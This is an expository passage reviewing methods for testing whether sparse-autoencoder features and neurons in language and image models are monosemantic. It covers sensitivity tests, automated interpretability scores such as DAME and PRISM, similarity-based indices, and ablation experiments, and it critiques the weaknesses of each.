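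Their rule matched any token that had been followed by "board" earlier in the text. The feature had high specificity except at its weakest activations. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some of the weak false alarms were inexact cases of the pattern that the rule didn't cover. The SAE also had only about 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary alone had 50,000 tokens, so it may have had to use combinations of learned features in place of those it lacked. They add that superposition would also cause some interference between features.

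In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 cases where the pattern was present but the feature didn't fire. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction. Often another word was a better candidate. In one stretch of computer code, for example, "on" had been followed by "Board" once but then by "Challenge", "Offer" and several other words.

The feature's sensitivity can't be calculated from the 68 misses alone, because it also depends on how often the feature fired correctly. If the pattern had occurred 680 times, the sensitivity would be 90%, but if it had occurred 100 times, it would be 32%. Not counting the misses as errors also changes the concept from "this token came before 'board' earlier" to "'board' is a good guess because this token came before it earlier". The new concept is probably closer to what the feature does, but a simple rule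 can't detect it.

The tests of rival explanations are better evidence. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, the feature fired only where "board" was next, whereas a feature for induction in general would fire on any repeated pattern. The feature also didn't fire at the end of a sentence about a student running her fingernails down "a chalk", as it would if it were for predicting "board" by any means. It did fire there when Kissane and colleagues added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

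Most concepts are harder to turn into a rule than a script or a repeated word. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal attempt to automate this by having language models turn written descriptions of features into search patterns. For about half of the features tested, the pattern matched the feature's firings almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 99.5%. For the rest, the description was too broad to varying degrees. For example, a description might mention only "Tom" when the feature fires on "Tom" just after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, testing on that data can't reveal the mistake.

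### How often does a feature miss?

A written description complicates any test of sensitivity. If a feature stays silent on a text that fits its description, either the feature has missed a case or the description is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem by doing without descriptions:

1. They search 2 million tokens of text for examples that activate the feature and keep 15 of them. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each example is cut down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.
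2. They show these examples to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts that share whatever the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. They run the new texts through the model under study. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the texts that activate it.

To keep the test fair, Tian and colleagues first dropped any feature that had fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, or that fired on less than 90% of its own examples once these had been shortened. For their main study, they sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, and 2,061 passed both filters.

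The test works only if the generated texts resemble the examples, so people compared single texts with a feature's examples without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the failed texts as unrelated. The group of real texts was small, but the percentages are close enough that bad generated texts probably don't explain most of the failures.

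Most features did well. Among the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a written description predicted their activity well, 82 (about 6%) missed at least half of the generated texts that should have activated them, a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Of these 82 features, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and eight fired on none of the texts. For three of those eight, the reason may be that the texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, with no context before them.

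The true share could be higher, because the filter removed rare features and probably many complicated ones. Tian and colleagues report that, in a separate group of 112 smaller SAEs, removing features that failed on their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features may work well with a longer context, so neither figure is clearly right.

Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fired, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. This counts against the hope that training larger SAEs will produce cleaner features. The filter excluded 79% of features in the largest SAEs, compared with 51% in those with 65,000, so the comparison covers a smaller and perhaps easier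 share of the largest SAEs' features.

Even a perfect score on this test doesn't show that a feature detects a broad concept. The generated texts imitate the feature's own examples, so a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello" could score 100% even though it misses nearly every other "Tom". The test also can't detect false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly argue that generated inputs in general favour descriptions that are too narrow. For example, generated pictures of dogs would all activate the pet neuron, making it seem specific to dogs.

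A feature can miss cases that look just like its examples. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one in some of the broader feature's cases. Features can also interfere with one another. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports experiments with artificial data in which inputs combined two known features. The combined inputs activated almost no unexpected SAE features, but they failed to activate some of the SAE features that fired for each part alone.

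Some SAEs, such as TopK SAEs, let only a fixed number of features fire on each input. The features with the highest activations fire, so a feature can fail to fire because others are stronger. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rare features in such SAEs stayed active on 69% of paraphrases of texts that had activated them. A modified method raised this to 75.5%. But the rate on paraphrases of other texts also rose, from 45% to 51%, so the gap between the two rates grew by only about one percentage point. Most of the apparent gain in sensitivity may come from features firing more readily on everything.

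When one feature is a poor detector, several together may do better. Counting a token as Arabic script if any of the relevant features fires would catch more cases, while requiring several to fire at once would remove false alarms. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a test of such combinations on images of a tench, a kind of fish. The best single feature in one SAE had an F1 of 0.446, and a combination of five reached 0.768. But for 12 of the 15 concepts in the study, the best result overall came from a single feature in a TopK SAE. A low score for one unit can therefore reflect how the SAE was built, and doesn't show that the model lacks a clear representation of the concept.

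### Two neurons that respond to JavaScript

Programming languages make good test cases because code is usually already labelled by language. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used such labels to compare two neurons from the same layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B. They had picked both neurons in advance using a different dataset, where a language model labelled the examples that activated each neuron most strongly as related to JavaScript, so the usual method would count both as JavaScript neurons.

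The test dataset contained functions in six programming languages, and JavaScript made up about 6% of the tokens. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and took the highest-ranked ones until they had as many tokens as the dataset had of JavaScript. Because these totals match, the number of non-JavaScript tokens selected roughly equals the number of JavaScript tokens missed, so an F1 of 0.98 means that about 2% of the selected tokens are not JavaScript.

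| Method of selection | F1 for JavaScript |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| Broad neuron | 0.09 |
| Filter based on short word sequences | 0.83 |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language | 0.98 |
| Narrow neuron | 0.98 |

One neuron did as well as asking the whole model, while the other did barely better than chance. The first neuron, the narrow one, also beat a filter fitted to examples of JavaScript. It belongs to a group of neurons with close counterparts in other models, but comparing only two neurons isn't enough to tell whether that explains the difference.

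Many of the broad neuron's highest-ranked functions were written in PHP, another language for building websites. Dravid and colleagues think the neuron responds to web programming in general. That would explain how its top examples could look like JavaScript in one dataset while other languages displaced JavaScript in another.

A poor JavaScript detector can still be useful for a broader purpose. Dravid and colleagues further trained an older language model, GPT2-1.5B, on each selection and measured its perplexity (prediction error, where lower is better) on JavaScript. Perplexity was 3.59 after training on random code, 3.23 with the broad neuron's selection and 3.02 with the narrow neuron's, compared with 3.01 for real JavaScript. The broad neuron provided much of the benefit even though its selection contained little more JavaScript than a random one, presumably because related languages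 share some syntax. Someone collecting code for websites might prefer the broad neuron, though nobody has scored it on how well it detects website code.

The test ranked whole functions, so the narrow neuron could be weakly active on every Python function and still score 0.98, as long as it was more active on JavaScript. The other five languages were Python, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP. The test didn't include TypeScript, which is JavaScript with some extra syntax, so it doesn't show whether the neuron responds to JavaScript alone or to both.

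## Can an automatic description or score tell one meaning from several?

Checking a unit against a concept requires someone to propose the concept first. Large SAEs can have millions of features, too many for people to read examples of each, so researchers use language models to propose the concepts. The usual method, automated interpretability, produces a written description of each unit and a score for how well the description predicts the unit's activity. A high score is weaker evidence that a unit is monosemantic than people often assume, because an accurate description can list several unrelated things.

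### From examples to a score

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They took each neuron through four steps:

1. **Collect strong examples.** They found the five excerpts, each 64 tokens long, that activated the neuron most, and rescaled its activation on every token to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. **Write a description.** GPT-4 read the excerpts and the numbers and described what the neuron responds to.
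3. **Predict held-out activity.** GPT-4 then saw only the description and some new excerpts, and guessed a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
4. **Score the match.** The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

About 1,000 neurons (0.33%) scored 0.8 or more, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which recounts the method's history and criticises it.

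Guessing a number for every token is expensive, so in 2024 the research group EleutherAI replaced step 3 with simpler questions. In "detection", the judge (the language model that makes the predictions) is given the description and a passage, and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether the unit fires on those tokens. This cut the cost of covering 1.5 million features from about $200,000 to about $1,300. The new scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the old ones, so the two methods agree only moderately about which units have good descriptions.

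A low score under either method may mean that the unit is polysemantic, that the first model missed a simple pattern, or that the judge misapplied a good description. High scores can also be misleading. Another group at OpenAI pointed out that the original score favours descriptions that are too broad. For example, "stop" scores well as a description of a feature that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

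### Five meanings, one good score

Zhang and Wang mainly object that the score does not reflect how many concepts a description contains. Suppose a unit responds to Socrates, Los Angeles, knitting patterns, tax law and HTTP requests. A description that lists all five lets the judge predict the unit's activity, so the unit can score as well as one that responds only to Socrates. The score therefore measures whether a language model can describe what the unit does, not whether the unit does one thing. Zhang and Wang conclude that claims of monosemanticity based only on such scores are "technically unsupported".

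Even a strict limit on the length of the description wouldn't exclude short lists, such as the ten-word list of five triggers above. In their own tests, Zhang and Wang asked for at most 15 words, but the model's descriptions averaged 23 words across 28 SAEs. When they raised the limit to 60, the average rose to 35 words and the judge's accuracy rose slightly, from 57% to 60%.

A polysemantic unit can also get a perfect score from a description that leaves out one of its meanings. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. The description mentions only Socrates, and a judge uses it to predict whether the feature fires on tokens from randomly chosen text. If the triggers are scattered at random, the chance that neither appears in 320 tokens (five excerpts of 64) is about $0.9999^{320} \approx 97\%$. When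 neither appears, the judge answers "does not fire" every time and is always right, as it probably would be with an unrelated description, such as one that mentioned only bicycles.

Adding examples that strongly activate the feature to the test solves this only if some of them are about Los Angeles. Features that fire on nearly every token have the reverse problem. A random test contains almost no tokens on which they don't fire, so false positives go unnoticed.

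### Ranking three examples

Zhang and Wang's replacement, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), ensures that every question includes texts that activate the feature strongly and texts that activate it weakly. They sort the texts by how strongly each one activates the feature and use the top 20 to generate a description. They divide the remaining texts into high, middle and low groups. The judge is given the description and one text from each group, without the activations, and ranks the three by how strongly they should activate the feature. A feature's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the judge gets the whole order right. Random guessing would get about one in six right.

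Suppose the Socrates feature is half as active on Los Angeles as on Socrates, and the judge must rank three texts, one about Socrates, one about Los Angeles and one about neither. With the description "mentions of Socrates", the judge can rank the Socrates text first but has to guess the order of the other two, so it is right half the time. Omitting Los Angeles now lowers the score. But "mentions of Socrates and, more weakly, Los Angeles" would get a full score, so Zhang and Wang's objection applies to DAME as well. They acknowledge that DAME neither lists all of a feature's concepts nor determines how many there are.

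DAME also requires the description to predict how strong each response will be, though monosemanticity doesn't depend on this. The high and middle texts both come from the upper half of the remaining texts. A feature that responds to a single concept could still do badly if the strength of its response depends on details too fine for a short description.

Zhang and Wang tested this sensitivity to strength with 80 artificial features. They compared the correct description of each feature with one that swapped the strong and moderate triggers. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Guessing activation levels, as in OpenAI's method, did so for 67, and asking yes-or-no questions did so for at most 22. DAME therefore has an advantage when strength matters, but neither description left out a trigger, so the test provides little evidence about detecting a second meaning.

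The other change concerns which features to test. Most evaluations pick features at random and average their scores. Zhang and Wang first rank the features by dominance, meaning a feature's share of all the feature activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They average this over many inputs, divide the features into four equal groups and sample 20 from each. They do this because a few features account for a lot of the activity. In a typical SAE in their study, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation. If those ten were all polysemantic, a plain average would barely show it.

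### A small gap for dominant features

Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs, mostly trained on small language models with between 70 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The judge ranked the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap varied with the design of the SAE:

| SAE design | Accuracy for the most dominant quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) |
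|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 |
| PAnneal | 67.1 | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 |

The overall gap of 2.3 points is less than half a question out of the 20 for each feature. It is statistically significant because there were so many SAEs, but the standardised effect size is 0.28, small by the usual conventions. About 65% of the SAEs had a gap in the expected direction, compared with about half by chance alone.

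Zhang and Wang suspect that training settings explain why the two remaining designs, Gated and JumpReLU, had no significant gap. The typical Gated SAE had 1,383 features active at once, more than the number of dimensions in the activations it was rebuilding, so no feature could be very dominant. The typical JumpReLU SAE had 682. Zhang and Wang also trained SAEs on artificial data in which they controlled the number of active features. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs trained on this data had a significant gap, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did, so the explanation seems to hold for JumpReLU but is doubtful for Gated.

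The gap also depends on the language model. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small, the dominant features did better than the rest by 2.7 points. When they extended the test to larger models, the dominant features did worse in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three sizes of Qwen3. So Qwen3, the only family they tested above 9 billion parameters, shows no sign of a general deficit.

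Changing the language models that write and judge the descriptions makes a bigger difference than most of these factors. For most of the study, both were Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Zhang and Wang repeated the test on six SAEs, using the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in one role or both:

| Writes the description | Judges | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | −11.3 |
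| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistral-7B | −3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | −18.8 |

The direction is the same every time, but the size varies almost sixfold. The six SAEs also started with much larger gaps than average. In two SAEs where DAME showed gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, yes-or-no questions about the same features showed none. The yes-or-no test may not have detected extra meanings, or the dominant features may just vary in strength in ways that are hard to describe.

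Zhang and Wang also ran a check that didn't use the judge. They trained SAEs on artificial data made from 128 known concepts and measured how consistently one concept was present when a feature fired, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means the concept was always present. The dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on the size of the SAE, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11. This makes it less likely that the gap is purely an artefact of the judge, but the difference is again tiny, and neither group was close to having one concept per feature.

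(Zhang and Wang also find that dominant features are more likely to write nearly the same direction as another feature, sometimes in different contexts. A score for one feature at a time can't detect that.)

### Describing each cluster separately

If a single description can hide several meanings, one alternative is to ask for several descriptions and see whether they differ. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

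1. They take 1,000 text excerpts spread across the top 1% of the unit's activations, not just the very strongest.
2. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector, so that excerpts with similar content get similar vectors. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the vectors into five groups.
3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens highlighted, and writes a label for the group.

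Every unit gets five labels, even if it has only one meaning. To distinguish units with one meaning from those with several, Kopf and colleagues turn each unit's labels into vectors and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. A score near 1 means the labels have much the same meaning, and a low score suggests polysemanticity.

The main example in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's study had called "possibly monosemantic". The paper's labels for this neuron include quantities such as numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. These look like separate concepts, but the labels for quantities and indefinite articles may describe one pattern, because "a" and "an" often express a quantity, as in "a year". The clustering could also have split a single grammatical pattern according to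 the topics around it.

This can happen because k-means sorts whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens, while the unit may respond to only one word in each. A unit for commas would fire in recipes, court rulings and football reports, and the encoder would probably separate these by subject. The labelling model would then have to identify the highlighted tokens as commas. It did something similar for a learned feature in Google's Gemma 2, where all five labels mentioned time and differed only in context.

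The fixed number of clusters can also be too small. If a unit has eight meanings and the method uses five clusters, some meanings must share a cluster. Kopf and colleagues tried different numbers of clusters and found that using more improved the best label but made the average label worse.

To check the labels, the researchers had a language model write ten texts to fit each one, then measured how often the unit was more active on these than on random texts, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions.

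That comparison is unfair because PRISM gets five attempts at each neuron. The average PRISM label scored 0.65, almost the same as a single description. In a control reported in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the language model labelled groups of randomly chosen sentences, and the best of five such labels still scored 0.68. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.68, which is still a clear improvement, but only for the best label. Evidence that a neuron has five meanings would require most of its labels to score well.

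The results for learned features are harder to interpret. The features from Gemma 2 had the most similar labels of any units in the study, so PRISM rated them the most monosemantic. But their average label scored only 0.43, which is below chance. The low score may be partly an artefact, because learned features are inactive on most texts and the formula gives no credit when a unit is equally active on both sets of texts. Even so, five labels can be similar and still be wrong, so the similarity score means little unless the labels also pass the second test.

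Seven people also labelled the clusters for eight units and rated how similar their labels were. Their ratings broadly matched PRISM's scores. For example, the human rating for one GPT-2 XL neuron was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. This supports the labelling and scoring, but not the clustering, because everyone worked from the same five clusters.

### Comparing the inputs directly

Other scores skip the written description and ask whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. (With labelled data, researchers can test for separate meanings more directly. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, check whether "space" activates different features when it means the universe and when it means a gap.)

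The MonoSemanticity score (MS) is the simplest of these. A separate, already trained encoder converts each image that activates the unit into a vector, and MS is a weighted average of the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It needs no labels, but it depends on the encoder, and some encoders give all images similar vectors. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images as 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A unit that fired on images at random would score about the same as these averages, so an MS of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing the encoder and its baseline.

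Filus and Pokuciński's own measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, avoids the outside encoder by using the SAE's other features. They describe each image $a$ by the set $B_a$ of features whose activation on it is above their own average in the training data. For two images that both activate the unit, the similarity is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either:

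$$s(a,b) = \frac{|B_a \cap B_b|}{|B_a \cup B_b|}$$

If one image activates features for wings, beaks and feathers and another activates features for wings, beaks and sky, they share two of four features, so $s = 0.5$. The unit's score is the average of $s$ over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate the unit.

The Tversky score and MS agree closely when the encoder spreads images out. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between them was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. The correlation varied more with CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński show two features of a DINOv3 SAE on which the scores disagree. One responded to islands and musical instruments and had a Tversky score of 0.12. The other responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food and had a Tversky score of 0.05. Both had an MS of about 0.3, but the more mixed feature ranked higher. The Tversky ranking looks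 more sensible here, though a few chosen examples can't show which score is better in general.

The Tversky score assumes that a concept appears in a stable context, as wings usually appear with beaks and feathers. This is reasonable for parts of objects, but not for colours. A unit that fired on everything red would activate alongside features for apples, fire engines and flags, and would get a low score despite having one clear meaning. The score also depends on how specific the SAE's features are. If a larger SAE replaces its "feathers" feature with separate features for ducks, owls and parrots, pictures of different birds will share fewer features, and the score for "wings" will fall even if the "wings" feature hasn't changed.

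MS and the Tversky score also average over pairs, so they can give a unit with two distinct meanings the same score as a unit with one broad meaning. Suppose half of a unit's images are cat faces and half are car fronts. Two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.1. About half of all pairs are mixed, so the average is 0.5. A unit for animals in general, whose images all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, gets the same score. A rare second meaning is even harder to detect. If only 5% of the images are cars, fewer than 10% of pairs are mixed and the average is still 0.82.

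### Looking for separate groups

The Polysemanticity Index avoids this by looking for separate groups among the inputs. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, applied it to an image network called ResNet-50. For each unit, they cut out the 50 image patches that activate it most, convert them to vectors with CLIP and use k-means to sort them into between two and five clusters. They then calculate three quantities:

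- **Separation ($S$)** compares how close a patch is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster.
- **Match with labels ($Q$)** measures how well the clusters line up with the class labels of the images.
- **Distinctness ($D$)** uses CLIP to compare each cluster with a list of phrases, and takes the gap between the best match and the second best. The gap is large if one phrase clearly fits the cluster better than any other.

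Clustering always produces clusters, even from random points, so Gupta and Kumar compare each quantity with what it would be if there were no real structure. This is the null calibration. For $Q$, they shuffle the cluster assignments 20 times and find the mean $\mu_Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ of the results. They then compute

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{Q - \mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}$$

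which is 0.5 at chance level and close to 1 when the match is far better than chance. They treat $S$ and $D$ similarly and multiply the three results. A unit at chance on all three gets $0.5^3 = 0.125$, and only a unit that does well on all three can get close to 1.

Here a high score means the unit is polysemantic. One high-scoring unit responded to column-like structures in 54% of its patches and to foliage in the rest. A unit that fired consistently on dog faces scored lower. But a low score doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic, because a unit with a dozen meanings and no clear clusters would also score low.

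The calibration is a good idea, and the shuffling for $Q$ makes sense, but the published method for $S$ doesn't. Gupta and Kumar say that they rotate all the vectors together at random to destroy the clusters. But a rotation preserves every distance between vectors, so the clusters remain and $S$ should change only through randomness in k-means. This procedure should therefore give an $\hat{S}$ of about 0.5 for every unit. They report instead that $\hat{S}$ perfectly separates real units in the last group of layers from the null data, so either the method is misdescribed or the result has another cause.

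$D$ checks that each cluster has a clear name but doesn't require the names to differ, so a unit whose clusters both matched "dog" could score well. $Q$ doesn't necessarily fix this, because clusters of terriers and retrievers would match separate class labels. Whether terriers and retrievers count as two meanings depends on the chosen set of concepts.

The scores are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated $D$ with a different text encoder, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old ones. When they used 40 patches per unit instead of 50, the new ranking of units had a correlation of about 0.42 with the original. These changes are too large for $D$ to be a safe basis for calling any particular unit polysemantic, although Gupta and Kumar describe the index as robust to reasonable changes in its settings.

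Their best evidence comes from an experiment on ten high-scoring units. They took an image that strongly activated a unit and replaced the patch responsible. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation slightly, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it. This suggests that the difference between the clusters affects the unit's response. But patches from both clusters were among the 50 that had activated the unit most in their original images, so if the unit simply responded to two kinds of patch, either kind should have kept the activation high. The drop suggests that the surrounding image also affects the response, which a score based only on isolated patches doesn't measure.

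## Does the unit do one job in the model's computation?

A description can predict a unit's activity perfectly even if the model never uses that activity. A neuron might fire on every Arabic token even though what it adds to the residual stream has no effect on later layers. Or its job might be to join up words that the model receives in many small pieces, as it often does with Arabic text. To find out what the model uses a unit for, researchers have to change the unit's activity and see how the output changes.

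Barez and colleagues require an effect on behaviour before they call a neuron polysemantic, and they apply the same standard to specialised units. Their example of an easily interpreted neuron is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Likewise, a feature's activation must both predict the concept and affect how the model expresses it.

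Under their definition, a neuron that responds to cats and cars is not polysemantic if researchers find an effect only on how the model processes cats. But they may have missed an effect on how it processes cars, since a failure to find an effect is often due to the experiment.

### The double test

If a unit's only job concerns X, ablating it should make the model worse at whatever depends on X and leave everything else alone. Writing $L$ for the model's loss, researchers can measure

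$$\Delta_X = L_X^{\text{ablated}} - L_X^{\text{intact}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = L_{\text{other}}^{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{other}}^{\text{intact}}$$

and look for a $\Delta_X$ well above zero and a $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ close to zero. The second half matters because some units help with everything. Ablating such a unit would damage the model's Arabic, but it would damage its English too. The test also needs a control, since removing any unit may do some harm.

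Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ran a test of this kind on groups of neurons in GPT-2. They used words with two unrelated senses, such as "bank". They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two senses differed by more than twice their typical spread, and sense-blind if the difference was less than half the spread and the neuron was still fairly active. They then fixed 142 neurons of one kind at their average values wherever the word appeared, and measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each sense. These are the results across 53 words:

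| Ablated neurons | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for sense B clearly pass this test. The result for sense A is less convincing, because ablating random neurons changed the perplexity on sense A more than ablating the selective neurons did, though in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating selective neurons was 6.6 times as targeted as ablating sense-blind ones. That figure matches the average for the two senses, but the ratio for sense A alone is about 2.7.

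The definition matters for the sense-blind neurons, which fire on "bank" whether it means a lender or a riverside. A standard measure would probably classify them as polysemantic, but ablating them barely changed how the model handled either sense. Ait Hou and Hwa think these neurons represent the word itself, before the model has identified which sense applies.

The double test gives little evidence about any single neuron when a group is tested together. For example, 20 of the 142 neurons for sense B might produce the whole effect. The difference between selective neurons and matched groups also seems to shrink in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating matched groups, but in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

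### Why an ablation can mislead

Redundancy is the simplest problem. If two neurons carry the same information, ablating either one alone may have no effect, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Suppose a model's loss on Arabic text is 2.0. It rises to 2.1 without neuron A, stays at 2.0 without neuron B, and rises to 3.0 without both. Ablating B has no effect while A is intact, but it adds 0.9 to the loss once A has been ablated.

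*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method based on this. It first removes the units already known to matter and then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. If $E$ is the rise in loss from ablating a set of units and $M$ is the set already removed, the growth for unit $u$ is

$$E(M \cup \{u\}) - E(M) - E(\{u\})$$

which is $1.0 - 0.1 - 0 = 0.9$ for neuron B. The method can find backups only for units that someone has already identified, and testing every possible combination in a large model is out of the question.

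Ablating a unit also changes the inputs to later components, whose outputs may then partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes the unit look less important than it was. But *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair occurs because a later component had been counteracting the unit and stops when the unit is removed. Suppose a unit raises the score for "John" by 3, and this causes a later neuron to lower it by 1. Deleting the unit removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2, even though no other component has started to compensate for the loss.

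Deleting a unit completely can't show whether another component is a backup that switches on or one that responds in proportion to its input. Reducing the unit's activation in steps should help, because a proportional response would change steadily, while a backup might appear only near the end. Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten attention heads were removed one by one from the language model Pythia-410M, the backup response grew and an existing suppression of copying fell almost to zero.

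The result also depends on what value replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so they used zero in all their main experiments.

They don't explain the difference, but it could come from fixing units at their average activation. If a unit has an activation of 10 on the 5% of inputs that contain its concept and zero on the rest, its average is 0.5. Fixing it at 0.5 removes most of the signal where the concept is present and adds a weak false signal everywhere else. With many units ablated at once, the false signals could add up. This would be particularly bad for the double test, because a perfectly specialised unit might seem to affect inputs that it doesn't normally affect.

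Finally, an ablation can miss a unit's role if the researcher measures the wrong behaviour. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if removing a unit made the network misclassify every picture of a school bus and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Gains on other classes can hide even that loss. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, a 2018 study by Bolei Zhou and others found that ablating class-selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes but often left overall accuracy unchanged because accuracy on other classes rose. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for.

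### Do networks need selective units?

Much of the early evidence on selectivity came from experiments that measured overall performance. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three image networks and found that those with a high class selectivity index did not matter more than others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

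These experiments could show only what happens when a unit disappears from a network that had been trained with it. They couldn't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss that a network is trained to minimise:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. In the second part, $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective because its units stand for the classes.

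They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Penalising selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that of the original network. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest setting they tried, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was down to about 25%. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity almost to zero and accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

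A network could avoid this penalty and stay selective by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units, much as superposition spreads a feature over several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. These were always more selective than the individual units, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced selectivity in general, although it didn't eliminate it.

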